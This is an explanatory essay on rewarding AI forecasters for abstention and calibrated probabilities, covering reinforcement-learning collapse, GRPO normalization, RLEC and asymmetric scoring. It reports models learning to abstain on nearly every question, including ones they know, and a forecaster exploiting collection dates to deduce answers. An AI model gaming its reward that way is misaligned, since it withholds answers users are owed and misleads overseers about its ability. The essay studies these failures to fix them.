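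A developer would need a confidence threshold between 99% and 99.99% to tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk by whether a model answers a yes/no question or abstains. A threshold of 99.9% requires a penalty of 999 points for a wrong answer. Answering "no" then has an expected score of −9 points if the model believes the risk is 1%, and +0.9 points if it believes the risk is 0.01%. The developer would learn only whether the model's belief is above or below 0.1%. A model that answers at a belief of 0.01% would incur the penalty once in 10,000 questions, so training would rarely include the outcome that the incentive depends on.

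Many thresholds together do reveal the probability. Suppose a model faces the same question at every threshold t from 0 to 1, earns 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one, and answers whenever t is below q. Adding up its rewards over all thresholds gives q − q²/2 if the answer is correct and −q²/2 if it is wrong. Doubled, these are

1 − (1 − q)² and −q²,

which is exactly the reward that Chandak and colleagues use for open-ended forecasting questions. A proper score for a stated probability therefore combines the incentives from every threshold, while an abstention reward supplies the incentive from only one.

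### When silence shares an output with the probabilities

In the cases discussed so far, the choice to abstain is separate from the reported probability and doesn't change it. Some classifiers instead divide 100% among the outcomes and an "abstain" option, so their outputs are no longer probabilities of the outcomes.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, train image classifiers this way, by analogy with a gambler at a horse race. The classifier bets a share bᵢ of its money on each outcome i and holds back a share h. A bet on the correct outcome pays o times the stake, and the money held back keeps its value. Training maximizes the expected logarithm of the final wealth,

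Σ pᵢ log(o·bᵢ + h),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i.

Suppose an election has three candidates whose chances are 90%, 8% and 2%, and the payoff is 2. Betting slightly more on candidate i raises the objective at the rate 2pᵢ/(2bᵢ + h), and holding back slightly more raises it at the rate Σ pⱼ/(2bⱼ + h). At the optimum, every use of money that receives a positive share has the same rate, since otherwise moving money between them would raise the objective. That rate is 1, because multiplying each rate by its share and adding the results gives the sum of the probabilities, which is 1.

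Suppose the classifier bets only on the favourite. Then 2 × 0.9/(2b + h) = 1, so 2b + h = 1.8. Since b + h = 1, it bets 80% on the favourite and holds back 20%. The rates for the other two candidates are 2 × 0.08/0.2 = 0.8 and 2 × 0.02/0.2 = 0.2. Both are below 1, so the classifier bets nothing on these candidates, because the money it holds back already protects it if one of them wins. Its outputs for the three candidates are therefore 80%, 0% and 0%.

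Reading these outputs as probabilities understates the favourite's chance and puts the others at zero. Rescaling them to add up to 100% is worse, since it makes the favourite certain. The right reading is bᵢ + h/o, which is the quantity inside the logarithm when Liu and colleagues rewrite the loss in their appendix. For the favourite, this is 80% plus half of 20%, which gives the correct 90%. For each of the others it is 10%, but only as an upper limit. The two long shots have a combined chance of 10%, and the classifier would give the same outputs if they had 5% each.

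If the classifier bets on a yes/no question, the less likely outcome's probability can be calculated by subtracting the likelier outcome's probability from 1. The classifier bets only if the likelier outcome's probability exceeds 1/o, where o is the payoff. With a payoff of 1.5, it bets nothing when its probability of "yes" is between one third and two thirds.

Users of these classifiers mostly want to know when to reject an answer. Liu and colleagues reject it when the share held back exceeds a cut-off chosen on separate data. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes another rule, which accepts the answer if the payoff times the largest bet exceeds the share held back. In the election example, this rule accepts the answer because 1.6 exceeds 0.2. The method works well for rejecting answers. On a standard set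 of small photographs, when each method rejected the fifth of images it was least sure of, the error rate was 0.66%, against 1.05% for a method that uses the highest predicted probability. But neither rejection rule recovers the 8% and the 2%.

Liu and colleagues also found that training with a low payoff sometimes produced a classifier that always abstained. This happened on the same photographs at payoffs below 6.3. They avoided it by training with an ordinary loss for the first 100 passes through the data.

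### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues' proposal relies on models adjusting to the threshold stated in a question. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. The models were given the same 500 trivia questions with different thresholds, and with or without a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

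| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that named the abstention reply raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. A sentence that permitted abstention without giving a threshold produced 55% abstention, and two paraphrases of the rule at 75% produced 35% and 10%.

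Raising the threshold increased abstention only slightly or reduced it, even when models had room to abstain more. Without the line, the model's abstention rate fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose. With the line, it already abstained on 93% of questions, which left little room for an increase, but four larger or different models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions increased their rates by at most 3.4 points.

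It is also possible that the models applied the threshold correctly to beliefs that were too low. A model that gives nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right should abstain on those questions at every threshold in the table, which could explain the behaviour with the line. It can't explain the behaviour without the line, where one model decided inconsistently on up to 40% of questions, for example by abstaining at one threshold and answering at a higher one. No fixed belief is compatible with those decisions, although stating a different threshold may have changed the belief.

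Moon therefore told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they did not need a belief of their own. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average response was 0.037. Two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored higher, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, using the prompt with the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

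Larger models seem to respond more, as the four frontier models did. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B abstained more when its confidence was lower and when the stated threshold was higher. With no stated threshold, it tended to abstain only when its confidence was below 38.6%. Moon cites another result in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of just 10%. A model can therefore abstain more as the threshold rises and still be far from applying the threshold it was given.

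Moon also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, on examples in which the question was answered only when an estimate of q exceeded the stated threshold, either 50% or 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 30%, which it had not seen. At 75% it answered 1%, but adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised coverage to at least 93%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same sentence undid its abstention too.

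### How training can end in silence

Fine-tuning teaches a model when to abstain through examples, while in reinforcement learning the model has to learn this from the reward. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model trained with the penalty rule (+1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining) drifts towards abstaining on every question, including those it answers well.

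Their simulations use a penalty of 4.5, which puts the threshold at 82%, and equal numbers of easy and hard questions. The model is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, so an answer scores 0.45 on average on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which gives an average of 0.225 across all questions. Answering everything gives an average of −1.475.

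A model answers a question with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a number it computes. If training could adjust v separately for each question, it would raise v on easy questions and lower it on hard ones. But a language model computes v for every question from the same weights, and at the start of training it barely distinguishes the two kinds, answering about 88% of both. An update that makes it answer fewer hard questions therefore also makes it answer fewer easy ones. The hard questions have the larger effect, so v falls on both kinds.

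Next the reward gradient vanishes. If an answer to a question is worth m on average, the expected reward is P·m, and its slope with respect to v is

P(1 − P)·m.

The factor in front of m falls from 0.106 at P = 88% to 0.001 at P = 0.1%. The model gets information about an answer's value only when it gives one, and at P = 0.1% it answers an easy question once in a thousand attempts. It could still learn that easy questions are worth answering, but only extremely slowly.

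Developers might expect the usual penalty for moving away from the original model to prevent this. It is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the original one. For a choice between answering and abstaining, its slope is

β·P(1 − P)·(v − v₀),

where v₀ is the original value of v. The factor P(1 − P) appears again, so the force pulling the model back vanishes along with the reward gradient. The remaining part, v − v₀, grows too slowly to compensate. As P falls from 88% to 0.1%, v moves only from 2.0 to −6.9. With β = 0.001, the pull back towards answering is 0.0089 times the shared factor, while the average push towards silence is 1.475 times it (as long as the model treats the two kinds of question alike).

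The total penalty for never answering is also small. Here it is β times ln(1/0.12), or 2.1β, while going from 88% answers to none raises the average reward by 1.30. The penalty would outweigh this gain only if β exceeded 0.61, but Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range. The penalty is small because this divergence averages over the new model's outputs, so it includes refusals that the original model would rarely have given, but the missing answers add almost nothing. The reverse divergence averages over the original model's outputs, so it grows without limit as the new model's answer rate approaches zero. It would keep the model answering at some low rate, but developers rarely use it.

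A developer watching the average reward climb from −1.30 towards zero could take this for progress. The gap to zero shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, and coverage falls towards zero along with it.

#### The runs on language models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a mixture of trivia questions it usually got right and ones it usually got wrong. The first word of each output had to signal an answer or a refusal, so the researchers could measure the exact probability of answering. They tracked that probability on 500 questions that the model could answer and that were kept out of training.

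In all three runs, the median probability of answering the easy questions fell from 100% to at most 0.8% within ten training steps, and to at most 0.002% by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 100% in all three control runs, which shows that the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the runs where the model stopped answering, the reward gradient was zero and the gradient of the penalty for deviating from the original model was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward gradient was 108.

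A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed, then recovered. This model started out more cautious than the smaller one, answering 51% of the questions it could answer. By step 10 it had almost stopped answering, and its answer rate stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. It began answering again between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median answer rate across questions ended at 100% and the mean at 65%, so the rate had not recovered on many questions. According to the theory, a model can recover once it has learned to separate easy from hard questions strongly enough, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the separation needed. The smaller model did not recover within its 8,000 steps.

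#### When collapse should and should not happen

The proof requires three conditions:

- Answering every training question loses points on average, which means that average accuracy is below the threshold.
- The decisions on different questions depend on a shared signal that stays within fixed limits.
- Abstaining is a separate action that the model chooses during training.

Removing any one of them prevents the collapse in the models that the proof covers. Che and colleagues recommend addressing the third by training the model to report its confidence on every question and applying the threshold only afterwards.

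An ordinary language model does not strictly satisfy the proof's assumptions, because it uses the same weights to decide whether to answer and what to say. The runs suggest that the mechanism still operates in such models. However, they cover only one model family, trained on mixtures chosen to meet the first condition, and Che and colleagues did not test models that can refuse in their own words at any point in a reply.

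Che and colleagues discuss two methods, TruthRL and TIAR, that other researchers used to train models on similar rewards without a collapse into abstention. Both use a penalty of 1, so answering every question beats abstaining once accuracy passes 50%. Their training questions were also selected or came with retrieved documents, which probably raised accuracy enough that the first condition for collapse did not hold. Che and colleagues add that a rising average reward over a normal training budget is not evidence against collapse, because the reward also rises during collapse. This account is plausible, but they did not rerun either method with harder questions or a larger penalty to confirm it.

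### How group normalization erases the penalty

The language-model runs only compared each reward with the mean of the others, so their collapse did not depend on dividing rewards by their standard deviation. Standard GRPO includes this division, which creates a separate problem because it can stop the size of the penalty from affecting training at all.

Suppose the answers in a group receive only two different rewards, and a share s of them receives the higher one. Let D be the difference between the two rewards. The higher reward is (1 − s)D above the group's mean, the lower one is sD below it, and the standard deviation is D√(s(1 − s)). After the division, the two values become

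√((1 − s)/s) and −√(s/(1 − s)).

D cancels out. The table shows the value training assigns to a single answer in a group of eight outputs when the other seven are abstentions.

| The one answer | Penalty λ | Mean subtracted | Also divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 | −0.875 | −2.65 |
| Wrong | 3 | −2.625 | −2.65 |
| Wrong | 9 | −7.875 | −2.65 |
| Correct | any | +0.875 | +2.65 |

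A wrong answer now counts as much as a correct one, whatever penalty the developer chose. Che and colleagues describe this as an effective penalty of one. If the model is right with probability q, the average push towards answering is 2.65 × (2q − 1), which is positive when q is above 50%. With an intended penalty of 9, a model that is right 60% of the time therefore learns to answer, even though it loses an average of 3 points per answer.

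This holds when answers are so rare that a group contains at most one. When answers are more common, some groups contain a correct answer, a wrong one and an abstention, and the size of the penalty then has some effect. With a penalty of 4.5, a question the model gets right 60% of the time falls between the effective threshold of 50% and the intended one of 82%. Training makes the model answer it less often while answers are common and more often once they are rare. The rate at which the model answers such questions settles at a lower level when groups are larger, and developers usually choose the group size for reasons unrelated to abstention.

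Che and colleagues tested the prediction by training only a small decision layer on top of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with penalties of 1, 4 and 9. The penalty made no difference below the predicted answering rate at any setting they tried. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the answering rate at which the penalty began to have an effect by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted factor of 4.

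### RLEC: a repair for stated thresholds

The same cancellation helps explain why Explicit Risk Thresholding, an earlier attempt to train one model for many thresholds, failed. The method put a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt and set the penalty to match, but the trained model behaved the same at every threshold. The method's developers blamed the noise from training on so many thresholds at once, and other researchers suggested that a single model lacks the capacity.

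He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, reproduced the failure and counted the different reward values in each group. Few groups contained all three outcomes, and these became rarer during training. Eventually most groups had a single reward value, so the model learned nothing from them. Most of the rest had two, and in those groups dividing by the standard deviation removes the threshold's effect on the update. Their method, RLEC, first drops that division.

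Dropping it exposes the model to the full penalty, t/(1 − t), which is 9 at a threshold of 90% and 99 at 99%. Prompts with high thresholds would then dominate the updates. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)^b. A correct answer earns (1 − t)^b, a wrong one −t(1 − t)^(b−1), and silence still earns 0. The expected value of answering becomes

(1 − t)^(b−1)·(q − t),

which is positive exactly when q exceeds t, so b changes the strength of the incentive but not the threshold. At a threshold of 90%, the rewards are 1 and −9 when b = 0, and 0.1 and −0.9 when b = 1. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so that the model receives a strong signal early and stable updates later.

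He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model on 30,000 mathematical and factual questions with thresholds up to 90%. On eight benchmarks, raising the stated threshold from 10% to 90% increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. The same change barely affected the behavior of the other methods that decide directly whether to answer. When He and colleagues put the division back into RLEC, the abstention rates at different thresholds became almost identical again. This is good evidence that the division was a main cause of the earlier failure.

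The control is only partial, since an accuracy of 81% is short of the 90% requested. The larger model came much closer on most benchmarks, but on SimpleQA its accuracy fell short of the threshold by 37 percentage points on average, almost as much as a model trained with no abstention reward. It would have scored better there by never answering. RLEC worked best on competition mathematics, where abstention rose fairly smoothly as the threshold increased in steps of one percentage point, even up to 95%, which is beyond the training range. A model may detect a faulty calculation more easily than a misremembered obscure fact.

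Removing the division is not enough. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B on factual questions with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and no division. None of the changes to reinforcement learning they tested produced a consistent improvement, though a separate model that judged finished answers did better on one of two datasets. Their rewards were 1 − t, −t and 0, which is RLEC's reward with b fixed at 1. This setting also failed to separate the thresholds during training in He and colleagues' tests. The two studies differ in other ways, such as Terven and colleagues' use of only 504 training questions per run, so the weak reward is a likely but unproven explanation for the lack of improvement.

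### From factual answers to event forecasts

These training experiments all used factual or mathematical questions, except *Deep Gamblers*, which used images. None trained a model to forecast events. The answer threshold applies exactly to forecasting questions that ask for a name, such as that of the next prime minister, because the answer turns out right or wrong. Moon's results suggest caution about any benchmark with an instruction to answer only above a certain confidence, because a small change in that instruction could change coverage more than a large change in the threshold.

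Suppose a forecaster that reports probabilities earns the Brier reward for answering and −0.16 for silence, so that an honest forecaster should stay silent between 20% and 80%. Suppose also that training divides by the group's standard deviation, and that a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one forecast. The forecast receives +2.65 if its reward is better than −0.16 and −2.65 if it is worse, however large the difference. Its reward is better if the report is within 40 percentage points of the outcome. An honest report of 25% therefore earns more than silence whenever the event does not happen, which is three times out of four, so training favours answering even though the expected reward of −0.1875 is worse than that of silence. On average, training with this division favours silence only for reports between 40% and 60%, instead of between 20% and 80%. This calculation leaves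 out any effect the division has on the probabilities themselves.

This full cancellation again happens only when a group has just two distinct rewards. Forecasts in a group usually differ, so they produce more than two, and some information about the size of the reward differences remains. That information is lost if the model rarely answers, or if it gives the same round number every time it does.

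The collapse could also happen in forecasting, because the factor P(1 − P) comes from the choice to answer, whatever form the answer takes. The first condition is then that the forecaster's average Brier reward is below the reward for silence. Turtel and colleagues' most profitable model had a Brier score of 0.190 on Polymarket questions, which is an average reward of −0.190, so a silence reward of −0.16 would meet the condition and one of −0.25 would not. Even with a silence reward of −0.16, if the forecasts improved quickly enough during training, the average might rise above that level before the model stopped answering.

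A fixed reward for silence normally removes uncertain forecasts first, which protects small probabilities. If training collapsed and the model learned to abstain regardless of its confidence, it would withhold forecasts of 1% too. A developer who rewards silence can watch for this by separately tracking how often the model answers questions about rare events, since an honest forecaster should almost always answer them.

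## Scores that treat events and non-events unequally

A developer who fears missed disasters more than false alarms may give a forecast's score extra weight when the event happens. Events can also go unscored more often than non-events, for example because a platform annuls questions when people dispute what happened. Both change the best probability to report, and one formula covers both cases.

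Let w₁ be the weight on the score if the event happens and w₀ the weight if it does not. With belief p and report r, the expected Brier score is

w₁p(1 − r)² + w₀(1 − p)r².

Apart from a factor that does not depend on the report, this is the ordinary expected Brier score of a forecaster whose belief is

w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)).

The ordinary score is strictly proper, so the best report equals this altered belief. The formula is simpler in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

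r/(1 − r) = (w₁/w₀) · p/(1 − p).

The derivation requires only that the score be strictly proper, so it also holds for the log score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the equivalent result for forecasts of a quantity such as inflation, where the best forecast is the true distribution multiplied by the weights and rescaled.

If a developer instead scores a question with probability w₁ when the event happens and w₀ when it doesn't, the expected score has the same formula. By Bayes' theorem, the altered belief is then the probability of the event given that the question is scored.

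| Belief | Best report if events count tenfold | If only half of events get a score | If only a tenth of events get a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| 2% | 16.9% | 1.0% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

Very small probabilities are multiplied by almost the full ratio. Giving a question extra weight regardless of its outcome is harmless, because w₁ and w₀ then rise together.

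Ordinary calibration checks cannot detect events that are missing from the scored set. Suppose each of 1,000 questions is about an event with a 2% chance of happening, 20 of the events happen, and 10 of those go unscored. The scored set then has 990 questions and 10 events, so a model that reports 1% on every question looks almost perfectly calibrated.

### Undoing the distortion

A reader who knows w₁/w₀ can recover the belief by dividing the reported odds by that ratio. A report of 9.2% has odds of 0.101. If events counted ten times as much as non-events in training, the belief had odds of 0.0101, or a probability of 1%.

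This fails if the ratio varies between questions in ways the reader cannot see, or if the model rounds. When only a tenth of events get a score, a model that reports whole percentages gives 0% for beliefs of 0.1%, 1% and 2%, and no later correction can separate them.

Developers can correct for missing scores during training by dividing each score by the probability that an outcome of that kind is scored. If half of events go unscored, the scored ones count double, and a forecaster that believes 2% again does best by reporting 2%. Developers have to estimate the unscored share from other data, because they can't work it out from the scored questions alone.

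Deliberate weights also create a risk that users will correct for the same costs twice. If a missed event costs ten times as much as a needless precaution, the user should take precautions when the probability exceeds 1/11, or 9.1%. A model trained with tenfold weights reports 9.1% when its belief is 0.99%, so a user who applies the 9.1% threshold to its reports takes precautions at about a ninth of the intended probability. Developers can avoid this by training the model to report the probability it believes and leaving the costs to the user's threshold.

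### Annulled, ambiguous and missing questions

Dropping annulled questions from a training set doesn't bias a model if annulment is equally likely after either outcome. For many rare events, it probably isn't. For example, a question about whether one country will sabotage another's power grid this year resolves "no" without argument if nothing happens. If the grid fails, people may disagree about the cause, and the platform may annul the question. If half of the questions where sabotage occurred are annulled, a model trained on the rest learns to report about 1% when the chance is 2%.

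The way developers write questions can also exclude some outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes datasets that researchers generated from news articles after the fact. News covers events more than non-events, which raises w₁ relative to w₀. One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, a question nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes/no questions correctly. Researchers can add altered versions of questions that resolve the other way, but Paleka and colleagues consider this only a partial fix.

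A training set made from later news also contains too few examples of some kinds of failure. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists write less about it afterwards, so a question generator is unlikely to produce a question about its third-quarter revenue. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked that question, and the correct answer would have been zero.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests scoring forecasts on questions without a clear outcome against a later market price or, if there is no market, against a later forecast by a model with newer information. If the reward is minus the squared distance from that later probability (a Brier reward), the forecaster maximizes its expected reward by reporting the average later probability it expects. This average equals its current belief if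 the later forecasts are well calibrated.

The method passes on any bias in the later forecasts, such as the effect of interest on long-running markets. The choice of questions can also add bias. Lee and colleagues see a case for using later prices that have moved far from the original price and ended near 0% or 100%. For rare events, this filter would distort the reports. A price of 2% can rise a long way but can fall by only two points, so the filter would keep the questions where the event came to look almost certain and drop most of the others.

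### Questions that can resolve early

A question like "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the deadline. A developer who collects the questions that have resolved so far will therefore collect too many that resolved "yes".

Suppose a platform has opened two-year questions at a steady rate for four years. Each event has a 2% chance, spread evenly over the two years. All the questions from the first two years have resolved. The newer ones have resolved only if the event has already happened, and half of the events that will eventually happen have done so. The developer therefore has 75% of the events and 50% of the non-events, a ratio of 1.5, and the best report rises from 2% to 3%.

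A model that knows when the developer collected the questions can score even better by deducing the answer. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveller from 2035 asking whether humans will find alien life before 2040, who can grade the prediction only if the answer is already "yes". They found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another could be deduced this way. Some questions, such as whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, can resolve early only as "no", so the direction of the bias depends on the wording.

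Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the collection date. In the two-year example, that means dropping the newer half of the questions, including those about events that have already happened. Turtel and colleagues applied such a rule to their test set, keeping only questions originally scheduled to close by the time they built it. They describe this as an extra step that they did not take for their training questions.

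#### Score truncation

Metaculus faces the same problem within a single question, because it scores a forecast for every day it stands and averages the results. Suppose a question runs for a year and the event has a 2% chance of happening, spread evenly over the days. If the average covered only the days before resolution, the first day's forecast would make up 1/365 of the final score when the event never happens, but 1/10 when it happens on day ten. On average, the first day's forecast would count about 6.5 times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't, so the best report on that day would be 11.7% instead of 2%.

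The incentive would fade as the deadline approached. Halfway through the year, the ratio would be about 1.4, and a forecaster whose belief had fallen to 1.0% would do best by reporting 1.4%.

Metaculus prevents this with score truncation. When a question resolves early, each remaining day until the scheduled close counts as a score of zero, and the average still covers the whole period. Every day therefore has the same weight whatever happens. Metaculus suggests thinking of each day as a separate question whose weight has to be fixed in advance. However, forecasters who correctly predict an early event get surprisingly small scores, because a good forecast that stood for ten days on a 365-day question counts for only those ten days.

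AI developers who train on several forecasts of one event also need to keep an early resolution from increasing the weight of the forecasts before it. Ye and colleagues do this by adding up the scores from different dates instead of averaging them.

### Judging forecasts only after disasters

If people examine forecasts only when a disaster has happened, w₀ is zero. The best report is then 100% for anything that could happen. Lerch and colleagues call the resulting conflict between accuracy and reputation the forecaster's dilemma.

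They give the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. Prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for failing to warn the public, though they probably would not have done so over a false alarm. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, which had been reduced to two years.

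Lerch and colleagues also simulated 10,000 observations of a partly predictable quantity. The accurate forecaster knows the predictable part, the uninformed one always gives the long-run distribution, and the exaggerator adds 2.5 standard deviations to the accurate forecast. The table shows their average log scores with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | All observations | Largest 5% only |
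|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Uninformed | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Exaggerator | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The exaggerator does far worse overall but does better than the accurate forecaster when the comparison covers only extreme outcomes. In further simulations where the quantity was easier to predict, the accurate forecaster did better even on the extremes, so the dilemma is most serious for events that are hard to predict.

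Sorting forecasts by outcome can also make an honest forecaster look bad without changing its incentives. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) discusses whether a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday had forecast too little demand. On the days when demand is highest, even a calibrated forecast will usually have been too low. Similarly, if an AI forecaster gives 1,000 events a 2% chance and 20 others a 50% chance, and both probabilities are accurate, about 30 events happen, and about 20 of those had a forecast of 2%. A reviewer who looks only at those 30 will wrongly conclude that the forecaster's probabilities are too low.

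Reviewers can avoid this by grouping cases by forecast instead of outcome, and checking whether about 2% of the events with a 2% forecast happened. If examining every uneventful case is too much work, they can examine a random sample and weight it to represent the rest. For example, a reviewer who checks every disaster but only one in twenty of the other cases should count each of those other cases twenty times. Without that correction, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% would get the best expected score by reporting 16.8%.

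### Catastrophes that nobody could score

Some events would destroy the scoring system. If a forecaster believes that someone would still compute scores after only one in ten global catastrophes, its best report for a 1% risk is 0.1%. If nobody would be left to score the forecast, w₁ is zero, and the best report is 0% at every belief short of certainty. A reader can't recover the forecaster's belief because all these beliefs lead to the same report, and a developer can't correct the distortion by giving events extra weight because no events would be scored.

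Training on questions about human extinction wrongly teaches a model to answer 0%, even if its developer expects to survive the year. Every such question that ever resolves will resolve "no", so a proper reward will always be highest for a forecast of 0%. Leaving these questions out of training removes that pressure, but the model's answers about extinction then depend on what it learned from other questions, and nobody can use outcomes to check them.

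#### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasters against one another when no outcome will be available. The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two independent groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the squared error of that prediction. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report sensible estimates, the best way to predict its median is to work out the right answer.

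Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in two studies. In the first, they randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, an ordinary proper score or no accuracy incentive, and had them answer questions with known outcomes. Forecasts under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those under the proper score, and both were more accurate than forecasts made without an incentive. In the second study, superforecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. These effects cannot be observed directly, because nobody sees what would have happened without the policy. The forecasters largely agreed, and Karger and colleagues judge that the forecasters' recommendations hold up in hindsight.

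The first study is the stronger evidence because it compared the forecasts with outcomes. It shows that matching other forecasters can work on questions where people have developed skill through feedback, but it can't show that the same people have any skill at estimating the risk of extinction.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't require accuracy. They imagine three people who win a prize only if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. All three could answer zero without any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once they agree on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If one of them is known to work hard, and all expect hard work to lead to the same number, only the careful answer remains stable. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* states the same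 assumption explicitly, arguing that accuracy is the natural meeting point if everyone expects the others to aim for it.

Other objections concern honest forecasters who work hard:

- A forecaster who thinks the other group is too optimistic should copy its optimism. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with good records give little reason to expect such a bias.
- A forecaster with private evidence should ignore it if the other group lacks it. Their answer is to use large groups that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.
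- Forecasters may be lazy. Organizers can require visible contributions to group discussions and award prizes for well-argued explanations.

These replies are weaker for AI forecasters. Fifty copies of one model will tend to miss the same evidence, so their chances of finding it are not independent. Two groups of copies could agree on 0% just because they had the same training. A developer would need different models or human forecasters in the second group, and at least some of them would need a reason to do the research. Forecasters also have little incentive to be precise about small risks, since the squared-distance penalty for reporting 0% when the other group's median is 1% is only 0.0001.

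In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios. They argue that better forecasts would save enough lives in expectation to be worthwhile, even if the improvement were modest and limited to forecasts one to five years ahead.

### Asymmetric scores that remain proper

A developer can penalize missed disasters heavily without distorting the report by weighting decisions instead of outcomes. Suppose a user takes precautions whenever the reported probability exceeds a threshold t. The loss is 1 − t if the event happens without precautions, t if the user takes precautions and the event does not happen, and zero otherwise. If the forecaster believes the event has probability p, the expected loss is t(1 − p) with precautions and (1 − t)p without them, so precautions are better exactly when p exceeds t.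 An honest report therefore leads to the best decision at every threshold.

Adding up these losses over all thresholds and doubling the total gives the Brier score, as with the abstention thresholds in the previous section. The developer can weight some thresholds more than others, and the total remains proper as long as the weights do not depend on the outcome. The table compares tenfold weight on events with tenfold weight on thresholds below 10%.

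| Score | Loss after reporting 0% if the event happens | Loss after reporting 100% if it does not | Best report at a belief of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Tenfold weight on events | 10 | 1 | 9.2% |
| Tenfold weight on thresholds below 10% | 2.71 | 1.09 | 1% |

The last score treats a missed event as more than twice as bad as a false alarm, but an honest report is still best. It also makes the difference between 0% and 1% matter more. At a belief of 1%, reporting 0% adds 0.001 to the expected loss, ten times as much as under the Brier score. (Training results for another weighting of this type, Beta(2,8), come in the next section.)

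Lerch and colleagues describe similar scores for quantities such as wind speed. The threshold-weighted CRPS takes the Brier score of the forecast that the wind will stay below a given speed, multiplies it by a weight for that speed, and adds up the results over all speeds. A developer interested in storms can put all the weight on high speeds. The score still penalizes a forecast of a storm that never comes. In the simulation above, with the weight on the top 5% of values, the accurate forecaster scored 0.018, the uninformed one 0.019 and the exaggerator 0.575 (lower is better).

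Some proper scores for extreme events don't depend on the probability a forecaster gives those events. When all its weight is above a cut-off, the conditional likelihood score depends only on how the forecast distributes probability among the values above that cut-off. A forecaster who gives a storm a 1% chance and one who gives it a 0.01% chance get the same score if they agree on how strong a storm would be. The censored likelihood score fixes this by adding a log score for whether the value falls above or below the cut-off.

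Giving the tail more weight in a score doesn't add evidence about the tail. Lerch and colleagues simulated tests that compared a correct forecast with one whose tails were too fat. Far out in the tail, tests based on the ordinary log score detected the difference much more often than tests based on the weighted scores. This is expected, because a difference in log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which gives the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions.

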